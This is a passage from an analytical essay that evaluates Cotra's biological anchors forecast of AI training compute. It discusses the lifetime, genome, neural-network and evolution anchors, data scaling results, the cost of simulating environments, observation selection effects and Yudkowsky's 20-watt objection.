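Horizon length is easy to confuse with the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses to track their progress. METR's time horizon measures a finished model's performance: it is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Cotra's horizon length is an input to her estimate of how much compute training takes. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective credits her report with introducing "time horizons", which treats the two as more alike than they are.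 A developer could train a model entirely on next-word prediction, with a horizon of about a second in Cotra's sense, and METR could find that it completes tasks that take a person an hour. That result would support the short-horizon anchor, because it would show that skills learned from next-word prediction carry over to longer tasks. A rising METR time horizon therefore doesn't mean that Cotra's horizon length is rising too.

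### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra combined three neural-network anchors, which differ only in horizon length, with three others. The medians in the table are for training a transformative model with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What biology supplies | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | Brain's running compute | 10^31 | 20% |
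| Genome | Brain's running compute and the size of the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | Brain's running compute | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | Brain's running compute and, loosely, generation times | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
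| All of these are too low | Nothing | None | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in 10^9 seconds, which is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra didn't think this would be enough, so she multiplied it by 1,000, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary, to get 10^27 FLOP. She raised the estimate because existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets, and because engineers do even worse against nature in the resources needed to make things than in the resources needed to run them.

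She then made a correction based on economics. If 10^23 FLOP were enough to train a transformative model, some company would presumably have done it already, so she set the probability that this amount is enough to zero. She also reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and moved its median up to 10^28, but hardly affected the anchors with higher medians. The argument is reasonable, but it is weaker if companies would not have recognised the opportunity or known which model to train.

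The genome anchor keeps the running compute of 10^16 FLOP/s but replaces the 3 × 10^14 parameters with 7.5 × 10^8, because the human genome contains about 750 million bytes of information. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller set than all possible large brains. Cotra doubts that researchers could build such a network soon. Each parameter would have to control millions of operations, compared with at most about a hundred in ordinary networks, and researchers would need to understand in detail how genes build brains to choose which operations each parameter controls. She finds the genome more useful as a rough guide to how much of a network's training has to involve long horizons.

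Cotra also had a way to test the genome anchor. She estimated that training an ordinary network about a tenth the size of a mouse brain to learn new video games as quickly as a person would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million. A mouse genome is about as large as a human one, so if genome size determined the number of training samples needed, the same training would cost only a few million dollars. Several groups had tried meta-learning by 2020 and none had come close to this result, which counts against the genome anchor but isn't decisive, because a cheap training run still fails if researchers choose the wrong architecture.

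Cotra set the weights by judgement, and says they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She treats the long-horizon anchor as the naive default, and thinks there is an 80% chance that either it or one requiring less computation would work. She gives the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expects tricks such as human feedback to shorten the default horizon by a factor of a few hundred. She gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would be too little, and assumes that if so, nobody builds transformative AI this century. She could see a case for raising that 10% to 25%, but not to 50% or more.

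The median of the combined distribution also falls within the medium-horizon anchor, because the anchors that require less compute together have 35% of the weight. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra considers optimistic for 2020, the anchor's median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars, thousands of times the annual output of the world economy. The forecast therefore depends on decades of falling prices, better methods and rising budgets. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, her distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and she spent most of her time on that distribution and relatively little on the trends that convert it into a date. At 3.6-fold growth a year, covering 20 orders of magnitude would take 36 years.

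The result was about a 46% probability that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's assumptions with those of participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Karnofsky summarises the original forecast as a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. He adds that the report is probably too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative about dates more than 50 years away.

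### How the data requirement changed after 2020

New evidence was most likely to affect the step from parameters to samples, because other researchers were about to measure that relationship on much larger models. When Cotra was writing, the leading study of language models was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They advised developers with more compute to use most of it to make models larger, and to increase the amount of data more slowly.

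Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that the best use of additional compute is to increase parameters and data at the same rate. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one). To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained with similar compute on much less text. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in one of the three methods behind the ratio, but their corrected version agreed with the other two.

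In Cotra's terms, the exponent α should be about 1 instead of 0.8. For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the new rule requires 6 × 10^15 tokens, about nine times as many samples as she assumed. That pushes the date back by less than two years. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is about 10^31 FLOP, which matches her median for the short-horizon anchor. The match is partly luck, because her short horizon centres on 32 seconds, or about a hundred tokens of reading, while the new rule is for models that get a signal from every token. Still, the short-horizon estimate held up after a major revision of the evidence behind it, and the medium and long horizons remained as speculative as before.

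The revised rule also implies a data shortage that Cotra's arithmetic leaves out. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 20 times that. Developers can reuse the same text several times or train on video, simulated environments or text written by other models, but nobody has established that 20 tokens per parameter is the right ratio for such data. Even if compute became cheap enough for such a model, a lack of data could still delay it.

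Developers now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the smallest of its Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Companies do this to save money on running the models, not because models have come to need more data. The ratio in Cotra's formula concerns the cost of training alone, but a smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users saves money overall by spending more on training to get good performance from fewer parameters.

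### What children hear and what models read

Cotra's comparison between human and machine learning understates how much more language machines are trained on. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which she equates to about 100 lifetimes by assuming that a person reads without a break for 32 years. No child takes in language at that rate. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train language models on a realistic amount of text, estimate that a child has heard at most 100 million words by about age 13. GPT-3 was trained on over 2,000 times as much. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, more than 200,000 times the child's total.

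Children learn from more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, more than the text in any published training set. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so the volume of visual data can't be the main reason children need so few words.

BabyLM provides some evidence about how much of the gap comes from methods that developers could improve. Entrants in the main track get 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and children's books, and the organisers test their models on grammar and language understanding. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reported that the best entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, largely by using a better architecture. Many teams tried to imitate children more directly by presenting easy material first, but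 this mostly didn't help.

So a model can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. This is evidence against the idea that neural networks inherently need thousands of times more language than people. It has less bearing on how much compute transformative AI will need, because grammar is a small part of what a scientist or an engineer knows. Entrants could also train on the same text as often as they liked. In the 2024 round, the organisers found a strong relationship between the compute a team used and its average score, and for 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the data. Repeating text reduces the amount of data a model needs but not the compute, which is the quantity Cotra's model estimates.

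### Whether evolution makes a lifetime the wrong comparison

A common objection to the lifetime anchor is that babies don't start from nothing. Cotra mentions that they may be born with some grasp of faces, of how objects behave and of the structure of language, which a randomly initialised network has to learn. If much of this learning happened during evolution, the estimate of 10^24 FLOP leaves out most of the computation required.

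The genome is too small to set the brain's connections one by one. Its 750 million bytes have to specify the whole body, and a brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so there is less than one byte for every 100,000 synapses. Nearly everything an adult knows in detail must therefore come from experience. The genome is more like the program an engineer writes before training starts: a layout for the network, rules for how it learns, and some drives that direct its attention. On this view, a lifetime is the right comparison for a training run, and evolution corresponds to the research that comes before it.

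But a short program can be very hard to find. Cotra thinks that natural selection improved the brain's ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, and the result could fit on an old hard drive and still be beyond what researchers can design. The lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP indicates how much computation training might take for someone who already had a learning method as good as the brain's, but not when anyone will have one. Yudkowsky points to the same dependence on knowledge. The figure is still evidence of what is possible with the right method, but evolution's contribution undermines it as an estimate of what the methods of 2020 would need.

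Later training runs support this. In 2024 Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, 38 times Cotra's estimate for a brain up to the age of 32, and the model was useful but far from transformative. With those methods, then, the transfer gap from a lifetime was more than 1.6 orders of magnitude. That is compatible with Cotra's adjustment of three orders, but also with much larger ones. In 2020 she saw no plausible way for researchers to reduce the usual data requirements quickly enough to train a brain-sized model with only the computation the lifetime anchor allows, which is a large part of why she gave that anchor a weight of only 5%.

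## Evolution as an upper bound on the cost of intelligence

The lifetime anchor leaves out the computation that produced the brain's learning method. Cotra's evolution anchor includes it by counting the activity of every animal nervous system since the first neurons. Natural selection works by trial and error, without foresight, so people who can plan and use theory ought to need less computation. If so, the total is an upper bound on the compute an engineered system needs, and the transfer gap is zero or negative.

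### Two arguments from evolution

In 1976 Moravec argued that birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and that animal intelligence should give us similar confidence about AI. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued along the same lines. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments in this kind of reasoning, which share two premises:

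1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then it is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce it.

Here, intelligence is "not hard" to evolve if small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life also end up with intelligent life.

The argument from problem difficulty has the further premise that anything evolution can do without much difficulty is not extremely difficult for engineers, so they will probably do it before long. It makes no assumption about their methods and gives no figure for compute. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the step from evolution to engineers needs separate support, such as evidence that AI researchers are good at finding new methods. But someone confident enough in AI researchers would not need the evolutionary argument. Shulman's slides for a talk,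 *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things easier for a modern civilisation than for evolution. He expects intelligent search to be generally much faster than natural selection, but by an amount that varies by problem.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms adds a different premise, that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection in a reasonable time. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that generates many variants of a solution, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. To assess this premise, Shulman and Bostrom had to estimate how much computing it would take to repeat that part of natural selection.

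### From neurons to a total

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons because testing variants usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a brain plausibly means running it. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, which is generous for smaller insects, they have 10^24 neurons in total. Multiplying by ten to include small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals gives 10^25. Humans add little to the total because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

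The computation needed per neuron depends on the model. Very simple models take about 1,000 FLOP/s. Electrically realistic ones take about a million, and the most detailed take up to 10,000 times more than that. In the other direction, models that treat groups of neurons together could take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple ones. The range is therefore from 1 to about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer also has to run 10^9 times faster than nature:

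10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (1 to 10^10 FLOP/s) = 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The high end follows from their factors, but the low end should be 10^34, a thousand times higher, and nothing in the paper explains the difference. The error doesn't help their sceptical conclusion, because it makes the task look easier. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they assumed that computers gain an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. At that pace, a century of progress would bring computers to about 10^31 FLOP/s, which matches the published low end but is a thousand times short of the corrected one.

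These figures are rates, so they can't be compared directly with Cotra's training totals. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the corrected range gives a total of 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. (The printed low end would give 3 × 10^38.) Running the simulation for ten years instead would cut the required rate tenfold without changing the total.

Cotra starts from nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at any time. She takes 10^21 as the population and assumes that each worm's nervous system performs 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP/s, slightly more than the 7 × 10^24 she gets for all seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each. For most of the past there were few people or none, while the population of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same, so she treats the nematode as the average ancestor. Animals split from other complex life about 600 million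 years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. The total is

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

This is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range because both imply that all nervous systems together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. The agreement is weak confirmation. Cotra counts far fewer neurons, since a nematode has only about 300, and allows about 30 FLOP/s for each. Shulman and Bostrom reach 10^25 only with the neuron model that requires the least computation. With the 1,000 FLOP/s model, their total would be a thousand times higher.

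Cotra's median is 10^41, as reported in a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. Some later commentary misstates it as 10^43 or 10^45.

The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP fails as an upper bound only if that much computation is not enough, so an overestimate can still be a valid bound. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed criticisms of the anchor, find the figure hard to take seriously. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, an amount Cotra's ancestral animals would have performed in two seconds. Yudkowsky also regards the evolutionary figure as a predictable overestimate.

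### What evolution used and what a rerun would take

The estimate of 10^41 FLOP could be too low for three reasons. Evolution may have relied on something that the estimate leaves out and that engineers would need extra computation to reproduce. Engineers may get less out of each operation than natural selection did. Or intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck, in which case repeating the same computation would usually fail to produce it.

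Ahuja and Schmidt note that critics of the anchor tend to confuse the computation evolution used to produce human-level intelligence with the computation people would use to reproduce it by simulating something like evolution. The amount evolution used is a fact about the past, even if it is hard to estimate, while the amount a simulation would use depends on choices nobody has made yet, such as how detailed to make the simulated world.

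Cotra's anchor uses evolution's historical compute to estimate the compute needed to train a transformative model by whatever method developers choose. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her hypothesis that human-designed architectures and training algorithms will be "about as efficient as natural selection". That could be true even if nobody ever simulates an animal as simple as a worm. Rerunning evolution matters to the upper bound because developers could in principle fall back on it if every other method failed, so the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of the compute a rerun would need.

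### Checking the total against Earth's energy

Ege Erdil, a forecaster, tried to bound the historical quantity without counting animals. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he starts from the energy that Earth radiates and from the Landauer limit on erasing bits. Ahuja and Schmidt give the steps. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which at the temperature of outer space would pay for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then makes several deductions:

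- two orders of magnitude because Earth's surface is about a hundred times hotter than space, and erasing a bit costs proportionally more
- two to three orders because a single FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four to five orders because real physical systems operate well above the limit
- two to three orders because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution.

This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Erdil says Cotra's number is not very different from his, although his is 10,000 times larger. He was looking for a figure that was "sufficiently big to be safe", so we should expect it to be higher. His estimate has the advantage of covering computation outside neurons, which Cotra leaves out.

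But Earth's energy budget limits only the energy that evolution itself used. Simulating evolution could take more, because a simulation can use more energy than the physical process it simulates. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge this, but still prefer the energy method to counting animals because Earth's energy budget is well known.

They then tried to tighten Erdil's bound. They reasoned that a joule used by a person yields more computation than the average joule reaching Earth, so they replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body. The brain version gives an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP and the body version about 2 × 10^40. Adopting the lower figure would bring Cotra's date forward by a little over a year. Their best guesses, as opposed to bounds, are 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37, which would bring the date forward by five to seven years.

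The new bounds are lower than their stated reasoning supports. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, all of Earth's energy over a billion years would produce 2 × 10^47 FLOP, which is higher than Erdil's figure. Getting down to about 10^40 requires a further reduction of more than six orders of magnitude, presumably because only a small share of the energy ends up in animals, but the written review doesn't justify that reduction. The revision came out of a part-time mentorship project, and Ahuja and Schmidt posted it as an unpolished draft. They also say that converting joules into FLOP in this way might be fundamentally flawed. I would not treat 2 × 10^40 as an improvement on 10^41, though the exercise suggests that the historical total is unlikely to be much higher than Cotra thought.

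### The environment nature got for free

Animals evolved in the physical world, but rerunning evolution on a computer would require a simulated environment. Cotra's estimate leaves out the computation this would take. Sempere objects that we can't compute what neurons do without also computing what they respond to. Even AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, needed a simulated board as well as a network. Sempere thinks the missing computation could add many orders of magnitude to the estimate, so he finds the anchor less persuasive.

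Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) raises the same problem and adds two more. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, she thinks a rerun would need a complex environment, simulated bodies to connect brains to that environment, and a space of possible brain designs to search. Given the state of virtual reality, she doubts that building the environment would be a technological bottleneck, but she thinks running it could take a significant fraction of the total compute. She worries more about the space of designs. Brains have elaborate feedback connections and change their structure over a lifetime, and nobody knows how to specify a set of architectures as broad as the one evolution explored. If engineers searched a set that contained no design capable of general intelligence, the search would fail regardless of how much compute they used.

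The amount of compute that simulating the environment adds depends almost entirely on the detail required. Sempere mentions simulations of Earth's atmosphere and the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt multiply the speed of the hardware by 10^16 seconds and get totals that are trivial next to 10^41 FLOP. But they count only one copy of Minecraft, which would have to accommodate 10^21 animals. The table adds two intermediate cases calculated from the same figures.

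| Simulated environment | Added FLOP over 10^16 seconds | Compared with 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Minecraft | 5 × 10^27 | Negligible |
| One atmospheric simulation | 4 × 10^29 | Negligible |
| One copy of Minecraft for every 10-metre square of Earth's surface | 3 × 10^40 | Adds about a quarter |
| One copy of Minecraft for every animal | 5 × 10^48 | About 50 million times larger |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 | 19 orders of magnitude larger |

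The last figure is from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the calculation multiplies 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, then by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes one FLOP per atom per second. They consider one FLOP far too low because atoms interact, so the compute needed grows faster than the number of atoms. They also find the factor of a million arbitrary.

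Shulman and Bostrom had already agreed that rerunning evolution would be hopeless if it required complete physical accuracy, but they thought this requirement was unlikely to be justified. An environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast instincts and good eyesight. Cotra similarly expected the model to take more computation to run than its environment. She observed that game-playing programs and their games used roughly comparable amounts, and that better play would probably need larger models rather than more elaborate games.

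These replies make the atomic simulation irrelevant, but they don't rule out the row above it. Nobody knows whether a worm-like creature needs surroundings as detailed as Minecraft to evolve towards something more intelligent. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to answer a similar question but gave up after about 20 hours. They found that specifying the smallest adequate world would defeat the purpose of the anchor, because the estimate would then depend on speculation about which environments would have been sufficient, rather than on the one in which evolution happened. That seems right to me, and it means there is no agreed estimate of how much compute the environment would add. The objection matters most to someone who relies on rerunning evolution as a guaranteed way to produce intelligence. Developers who train on recorded text and images need hardly any compute for the environment, but they are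 no longer repeating evolution, so they have to argue separately that their method is at least as efficient.

### Selection for other things

Engineers might develop intelligence more efficiently than evolution did, because most natural selection had little to do with intelligence. For example, Shulman and Bostrom note that immune systems and parasites continually evolve against each other, and that selection has to keep removing harmful mutations it already removed in earlier generations. Greater intelligence can also do an animal more harm than good, because a larger brain needs more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, use progressively harder tests, and stop each test once the result was clear instead of simulating a whole life.

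Cotra adds that population sizes in nature depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, so there is no reason 10^21 worms should be the right number for finding good brain designs. She suspects it was far too many. Survival is also a noisy measure, since a clever animal may die by accident. An artificial test could measure the desired behaviour much more cleanly.

So a well-designed rerun would plausibly need much less than 10^41 FLOP for the brains, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much less. Shulman and Bostrom write that the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. The size matters because their argument from evolutionary algorithms might require savings of up to 30 orders of magnitude to bring their high estimate within reach, and they doubted that the argument would succeed. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn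 reduced the anchor's weight from Cotra's 10% to 3% because modern training methods work better than evolutionary algorithms.

The upper bound holds if better selection saves more computation than the estimate leaves out. If better selection saves ten orders of magnitude and the environment adds eight, the bound holds. If it saves only five, the bound fails. Neither quantity has been measured, but the bound is more likely to hold than not, because the waste in natural selection is well documented and the need for a very detailed environment is conjectural.

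### Would evolution succeed a second time?

Both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments assume that intelligence is not hard to evolve. Inferring this from the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves on worlds that produced observers.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a scenario they call Hard Intelligence, in which evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of that one planet would find that evolution had produced them, as would the inhabitants of a universe where nearly every planet with life produces intelligence. Shulman contrasts this with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we should not expect to find it on Earth, so finding it is evidence that it isn't very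 hard, whereas we would find intelligence on our own planet either way.

If Hard Intelligence were true, 10^41 FLOP would still be a correct figure for the compute evolution used, but it would not bound the compute needed to evolve human-level intelligence again. A rerun would almost certainly produce animals no more intelligent than worms, or perhaps crows.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and the two main rules give very different answers. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, an observer's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

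Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA you should be about 99% confident in heads, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Under SIA you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

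Under SSA, the existence of human intelligence is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because all intelligent beings live on planets where it did evolve, however rarely that happens. We therefore have to look for other evidence. SIA strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as under Hard Intelligence. This factor outweighs any evidence a biologist could produce.

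SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence, because if intelligence always evolved quickly, few observers would be on a planet where it took billions of years, in a galaxy with no visible aliens. But SIA still gives Hard Intelligence a negligible probability. Shulman and Bostrom understand why people might object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no data. SIA also implies that if you give any positive probability to the world containing infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain that it does. Unless we accept that implication, we have to examine the evolutionary record before relying on the evolutionary argument.

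### Evidence from other animals

Observation selection guarantees that intelligence evolved at least once on our planet, but not that anything similar evolved twice. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, even under SSA.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Our lineage split from the crow's about 300 million years ago and from the elephant's about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If getting from a worm to this level of ability had required extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising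 to see it happen several times.

Shulman and Bostrom find three gaps in this evidence. First, neurons evolved only once, in an ancestor that all these animals share. That ancestor may have had some lucky feature that made its nervous system easy to extend, just as eyes in very different animals all use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor. Second, a crow's or an octopus's brain might, like a chess program, work in a way that can't scale up to human-level intelligence. Third, no other lineage has reached the human level. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, and people have driven many large animals to extinction.

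Convergent evolution is good evidence against very improbable steps between the first nervous systems and animals like crows. It provides little evidence about how improbable the origin of neurons was, or the step from clever animals to people.

### Evidence from timing

The physicist Brandon Carter used the date of our arrival to argue that intelligence is probably rare. Intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on Earth, out of a habitable period of roughly 5.5 billion. The time it typically takes to evolve has no obvious connection with the lifetime of the Sun, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. If the typical time were much shorter, we would expect intelligence to have appeared earlier. The typical time is therefore probably much longer, and intelligence evolved unusually early on Earth by chance.

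Carter and Hanson also showed that the timing of evolutionary events limits the ways luck could have produced intelligence. Suppose that intelligence requires a sequence of "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the habitable period. Hanson compares them to locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. In the attempts that succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time, even if one would take an hour on average and another a million years. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the interval between hard steps.

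For n hard steps that all happen within the habitable period, the chance that they finish within the first fraction x of it is x^n. People appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, with some 1.1 billion years left. For seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8^7, or 21%. For a hundred steps, it is less than one in a billion. Earth's timeline therefore fits a few very improbable steps but not a long series of them. However, the calculation can't rule out that most planets quickly evolve a kind of nervous system that can't be improved much. Few planets would then produce intelligence, but those that did would have an ordinary timeline.

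Biologists may yet reject the idea of hard steps altogether. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) reports on recent research suggesting that these events were not so improbable, and that environmental conditions strongly influenced when they happened. If complex life had to wait for changes in the environment, our late arrival is weaker evidence of luck than Carter supposed.

The recent steps matter most to AI, because developers already have computers and don't need to repeat the origin of life. Erdil suggests that the change from apes to people happened far too fast to be a hard step. If so, and if the abilities that matter for general intelligence emerged in that period, the evolution anchor needs no correction for luck. But the model doesn't rule out a single hard step there. Observers always appear soon after the last step is complete, so that step will look recent to them even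 if it had been possible for a long time before it happened. Animals as clever as crows or monkeys might have existed for tens or hundreds of millions of years before one lineage happened to complete the step. Shulman and Bostrom infer only that there was at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and Shulman lists a hard step between clever animals and people among the major possibilities.

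### How much compute the luck could be worth

In the discussion under Erdil's question, the machine-learning researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman) argued that running one search N times as long is much more useful than running N searches in parallel and picking the best. So even if Earth was one lucky planet among N, a rerun might take less than N times as much computation as Earth's evolution did. Erdil agreed, and used the hard-step model to estimate how much longer than Earth's evolution a single search would have to run.

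N now stands for the number of hard steps. The chance that a planet completes all of them in a time T is proportional to T^N, as long as T is short compared with the time each step normally takes. Erdil uses a rough estimate from Hanson's work on alien civilisations that a given planet has a 10^-20 chance of producing a civilisation that expands into space within ten billion years. To raise this chance to about 50%, T must increase by 20/N orders of magnitude. If computation is proportional to time, the computation required increases by the same factor.

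| Hard steps | Correction in orders of magnitude | Delay at 3.6-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 36 years |
| 2 | 10 | 18 years |
| 3 | 6.7 | 12 years |
| 6 | 3.3 | 6 years |
| 10 | 2 | 3.6 years |

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson estimates about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12, and that Erdil's correction is up to six orders of magnitude. That correction would raise Cotra's estimate from 10^41 to as much as 10^47 FLOP.

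The correction could be larger than six orders of magnitude, though. The formula assumes that the steps were equally unlikely, and if one was much less likely than the others, a rerun would have to last long enough for that one. We can't tell from the timing whether this is so because, as with Hanson's locks, a step that normally takes a trillion years would look the same in the record as one that normally takes ten billion. The correction could also be zero. Cotra starts counting at the first neurons, so if the unlikely steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, developers don't have to repeat them and the estimate of 10^41 stands.

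The bound therefore depends on where the improbable steps in evolution were. The animal evidence makes them unlikely between early nervous systems and crows or octopuses. But if evolution was unusually lucky in the kind of neuron it produced, or if getting from clever animals to people took one very improbable step, 10^41 FLOP would be too little to rerun evolution, and nobody can estimate the shortfall from the record of a single planet.

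## Yudkowsky's energy comparison, and whether dissimilarity refutes or weakens

A missing environment or a lucky evolutionary step makes the evolution figure too low, but someone who knew the size of the error could correct it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky makes the broader objection that no correction can make a biological anchor usable, because an AGI will use computation too differently from brains or evolution for anyone to compare the amounts. His main argument is about electricity.

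### The argument from 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply computers with 20 watts. Yudkowsky argues that forecasts based on the brain's computation have the same form as this absurd one:

1. Nobody can infer from the brain's 20 watts when AGI will arrive.
2. The inference fails because brains and computers use energy in very different ways.
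3. Brains and AGI will use computation in ways that are just as different.
4. So nobody can infer from the brain's computation when AGI will arrive.

He makes the same argument about evolution's computation, since researchers who invent a program and then train it do nothing like natural selection.

One might reply that we know how differently brains and computers use energy, but not how differently they use computation. Neurons get energy from food and use it to pump ions across their membranes, while chips use electricity to switch transistors. Nobody can describe in similar detail how a brain uses computation, let alone how the first AGI will. Yudkowsky thinks this ignorance makes the computation comparison worse, because if we know little about either process, we have no reason to expect one quantity to track the other. As he puts it, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He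 adds that anyone who learned the details would find the two processes so different that they would abandon the comparison, and that people who can foresee changing their minds this way should do so now.

The principle behind that last step is correct, but it helps his argument only if he is right about what people would learn. Some details have turned out opposite to what he expected. For example, the very simple units in Lappalainen's model of the fly's visual system came to behave much like real fly neurons.

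Two very different mechanisms can also need similar amounts of something. James Watt rated steam engines by the number of horses they could replace. A horse eats oats and an engine burns coal, so a horse's feed is a poor guide to an engine's fuel use. But the work needed to pump water out of a mine depends on the mine's depth and the amount of water, so the horses' output was a good guide to how powerful an engine the owner needed. Whether Yudkowsky's third premise is true therefore depends on whether computation is more like the feed or the pumping. Nobody has proved the minimum amount of computation that general intelligence requires, and brains could be using far more than that.

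### What a 20-watt forecast gets wrong

The 20-watt forecast assumes that an AGI needs about as much power as a brain. It also assumes that developers are held back by a lack of power, so that AGI arrives when they have enough of it.

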